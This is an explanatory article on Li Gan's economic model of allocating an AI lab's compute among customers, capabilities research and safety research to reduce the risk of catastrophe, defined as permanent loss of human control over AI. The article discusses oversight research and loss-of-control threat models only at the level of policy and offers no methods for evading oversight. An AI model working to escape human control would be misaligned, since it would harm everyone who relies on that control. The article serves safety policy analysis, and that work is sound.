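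Several later proposals would give safety a share of a lab's resources, so the amount grows with the lab. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If budgets divide roughly as compute does, that is more than five times Anthropic's July figure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 sets no amount of compute for safety.

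Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, focus on reducing the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In their example, a lab cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent and gives customers 51 percent, which leaves 29 percent for everything else. The lab would log the chips, model and data behind each job, and auditors would check the records. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not stop a lab determined to cheat, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. An error that size matters little for a 46-point cut, but it could matter a great deal for a minimum safety share, since safety research at Anthropic seems to use only about 4 percent of all compute.

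The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests a conditional rule instead of a permanent share. Analysts would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks and set a threshold for each. A lab that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that research to serving customers, developing new applications, or making automated research safer.

These proposals differ on whether the compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to answer that question.

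### Three uses for the same chips

In Gan's model, a lab divides its compute between serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. At what Gan calls full speed, customers get 45 percent, capabilities research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. The model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the top human experts. The lab's stock of compute doubles every six months, so even a constant share provides more compute over time.

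Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end:

monthly gain in capability = φ(F) · √(x·K)

*K* is the lab's total compute, and *x* is the share used for capabilities research. The term φ(F) represents how much faster research becomes as models improve. By the end of the period, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

Because research speed depends on the square root of compute, a lab that halves *x* still progresses at 71 percent of its former speed. If its stock of compute never grew, research that would have taken 18 months would finish 7.5 months late. But compute doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every twelve. The research completed by month *t* is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which reaches 1.83 at full speed after 18 months. The slower lab completes the same amount of research when this expression reaches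 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, in month 22.1. It finishes only 4.1 months late because it does more of its research after its compute has grown.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*:

monthly gain in knowledge = σ · (½ + ½ · √(y/5%))

The share of compute for safety is *y*, and σ is how much the lab learns each month at the original 5 percent share. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab can learn a good deal by studying the models it has already released. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by 21 percent, and almost tripling it, to 14.8 percent, speeds up learning by 36 percent.

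Finally, the danger in any month, or hazard, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · monthly gain in capability] · e^(−S)

In the model, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, *h* is the state risk from spending a month at a given level of capability, and *k* is the risk from each step up in capability. A slower lab therefore accumulates more state risk but takes the same steps. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. *H* is the total hazard over all months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

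Gan takes the size of the danger from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development goes at full speed and 40 percent if developers have to make a convincing case for safety before they proceed. Gan treats this drop in risk as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets σ to match. At the original 5 percent share, the lab then learns enough in about eight months to halve all later danger. Safety research in the model is therefore very productive by assumption.

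### How much risk the baseline removes

Gan's regulator tries to make risk as low as possible within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The second limit represents the threat of a rival overtaking the lab.

If all the additional safety compute comes from customers, the lab can cut their share from 45 to 35.2 percent without exceeding the limit on lost services. This raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. Capabilities research stays at 50 percent, so no new model is delayed.

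| Rule | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Up to eleven changes | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

Customers lose no more under the last two rules than under the second, but the last two reduce risk further because the lab spends most of the safety compute early. What the lab learns in the first month makes every later month safer, and three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because the lab then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

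The proportional reduction in hazard doesn't depend on how dangerous it is to go at full speed. If the initial risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the most flexible rule lowers it to about 14 percent. It lowers an initial risk of 5 percent to 2.6 percent.

### Who should give up the compute?

Taking compute from capabilities research would make safety research more effective, because the lab would have more time to learn before each dangerous model arrived. When the shares are close to the constant ones in the table, moving a percentage point of compute from capabilities research to safety cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than taking that point from customers. But it delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, a little over three days, and customers wait longer for better models.

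How much customers lose from that delay depends on what happens to the chips when the period ends. Gan assumes that the lab then stops its capabilities research, which frees half its compute. If customers can use all of it, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so they lose a great deal with each month's delay. They lose less overall if the compute for safety research comes from their own share. If the freed chips suit only training, customers stay at 45 percent and lose less if the compute comes from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research is better for customers only if they would end up with less than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute.

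A lab may be able to move some chips from capabilities research to safety research but not others. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to any use, but warns investors that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

The break-even share moves a long way when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even share | Cheaper source |
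|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how many freed chips customers can use |
| Capabilities research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capabilities research |
| Capabilities research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capabilities research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
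| Customers can lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capabilities research |
| Customers gain little from additional compute | 239.9% | Capabilities research |

A break-even above 95 percent means that taking compute from capabilities research sacrifices less value, even if customers could use every freed chip. The 65 percent row shows that losing one percentage point of the lab's chips slows capabilities research less when it already uses most of them. In the last row, customers who already have a lot of compute gain little from more but lose a lot when the lab cuts the compute they depend on.

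The pace of AI development has little effect on the break-even, which stays between about 60 and 64 percent whether the period lasts 9, 18 or 36 months.

Gan calculates that capabilities research is a cheaper source of compute for safety research than customers are once it uses more than 64 percent of a lab's compute, however much customers can use. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. Gan concludes from these figures that Anthropic should fund additional safety research by slowing its capabilities work.

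This conclusion is less certain because the 73 percent includes free users. Tom's Hardware adjusts for them and estimates a minimum of 66 percent. Subtracting 6 percent of that for safety leaves about 62 percent. The true share may be higher, because the adjustment for free users was an upper limit. It may also be lower, because the remainder includes staff using Claude for ordinary work. Anthropic could therefore be above or below 64 percent. Estimates for OpenAI also vary, from about three quarters of its compute spending going to research and development in 2024 to about half in 2025.

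Gan has another argument that doesn't depend on the exact share. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply. If it still keeps chips for research, it presumably values that use more than the money customers would pay for them. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, a private return that is largely the rivals' loss. A regulator who ignored that part and counted the risk of catastrophe would value the research less than the lab does.

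### Why spillover matters most

A regulator would have to choose the shares before knowing how well safety research works, so Gan tests fixed shares against 13 possible versions of safety research. In some versions it is less productive, or its lessons apply less well to stronger models. In three of them it also advances capabilities. For each version, Gan calculates the regulator's regret, which is how much higher the risk of catastrophe is than if the regulator had known the truth when choosing. The best fixed shares are those with the smallest worst-case regret.

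In the ten versions without spillover, the regret is at most 0.15 percentage points. Learning how productive safety research is would barely improve the regulator's decision, because about the same shares are best either way. With spillover, the regret can reach 5.90 points if customers can use all the freed chips. Knowing in advance whether spillover exists would eliminate this worst-case regret, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

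The regret arises because the regulator allocates too little compute to safety research. When safety work also improves the models, the lab finishes sooner and customers lose less, so the regulator could have allocated more compute to safety without exceeding the limit on lost services. The earlier worry was that this spillover could make oversight research harmful, but a regulator who knew about it in advance could set all three shares to allow for it.

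A research manager could offset the capabilities progress that comes from oversight research by taking some of its compute from capabilities research. Suppose ten units of compute for oversight advance the frontier as much as three units for capabilities research. If at least three of the ten come from capabilities research, dangerous models arrive no sooner than before. An individual researcher can't make that adjustment, so her oversight work still speeds up capabilities, which counts against it whenever earlier capabilities are harmful.

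The regulator in Gan's model doesn't know in advance whether safety work advances capabilities, but it can see which compute goes to that work. Real regulators would have to rely on the lab's own labels, and Anthropic does not yet keep the records regulators would need to check those labels. Anthropic assesses its compute as a whole instead of by job, and the 6 percent figure came from best-effort labels.

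### Assumptions that could reverse the advice

The hazards in the model are assumptions, and the most important one may be that the danger ends after 18 months. Gan justifies this by supposing that an AI better than the top experts can help align its successors if people still control it. In a version where the danger continues, the best fixed shares for the 11.5 percent limit leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Continuing danger barely changes which activities should give up compute, but it means that the 57.7 and 51 percent figures cover only the risk during those 18 months.

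The model also has only one lab, which obeys the regulator. The 12-month limit assumes that a rival needs about a year to catch up, although Bostrom says any such lead is now a few months at most. Small cuts could still delay the lab by less than that. If freed chips can't serve customers, the best constant rule cuts capabilities research from 50 to 40.7 percent, and the lab finishes only 1.2 months late. But the model leaves out how a rival might respond, such as by speeding up or hiring the lab's researchers.

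Gan's paper is a preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and he says he checked all of it. The simpler results, including the 4.1-month delay and the one-fifth gain in learning, are easy to confirm by hand, but the more flexible rules are only the best that a computer search found.

### What a point of compute has to achieve

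Gan's model can be used to test how much depends on the productivity of safety research, but it assigns all safety research the same productivity, so it can't be used to decide whether extra compute should go to debate, interpretability or tests for dangerous capabilities. Near the constant shares in the first table, moving one percentage point of compute from capabilities research to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1.7 percentage points. If the risk at full speed is only 5 percent, the same move lowers it by about 0.15 points.

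The move also delays progress by a little over three days. If each day is worth $27 billion, as in the worked example's optimistic case, society loses about $90 billion, and a risk reduction of 0.0027 points is enough to offset that. On Gan's assumptions, moving the compute is easily worthwhile. If the lab isn't the leader, the world may lose less than three days.

The decision is much closer under the earlier estimates for oversight, in which a whole new method reduces risk by 0.05 points under favourable assumptions and 0.0004 points under unfavourable ones. If one point of compute over the 18 months produces a tenth of such a method, the reduction is 0.005 points in the favourable case, nearly twice what is needed to justify the move, and 0.00004 points in the unfavourable case, less than a sixtieth of what is needed. If getting capabilities a day earlier is instead a loss to society,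 the move is worthwhile as long as the oversight research does no harm itself.

Oversight experiments with human judges also need participants more than chips. In Gan's model, when nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, a lab should take chips away from capabilities research regardless of what customers can do with them. In that case, the main benefit is that delaying capabilities research gives the oversight team more time to work. A rule requiring a minimum share of compute for safety wouldn't account for this, and might push labs towards whichever safety projects use the most chips. Training a model against a judge needs a lot of compute, however, so a lab doing that work has a better reason to move compute to safety research.

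The advice to spend early is also less certain for oversight. Gan's baseline assumes that a lab learns as much from a month of safety work at the start as at the end, and that the lessons still hold for much stronger models. Early work on debate had to wait for larger models than its inventors expected, and a judge who can supervise one model may fail with the next. Gan finds that safety compute should still fall over time relative to customers' compute unless safety research becomes more than about three times as productive during the period. Research on some oversight methods could easily exceed that threshold, if the methods hardly work until models can argue well or find each other's mistakes. For those methods, a lab would do better to save some of the compute until it has the models to test them on.
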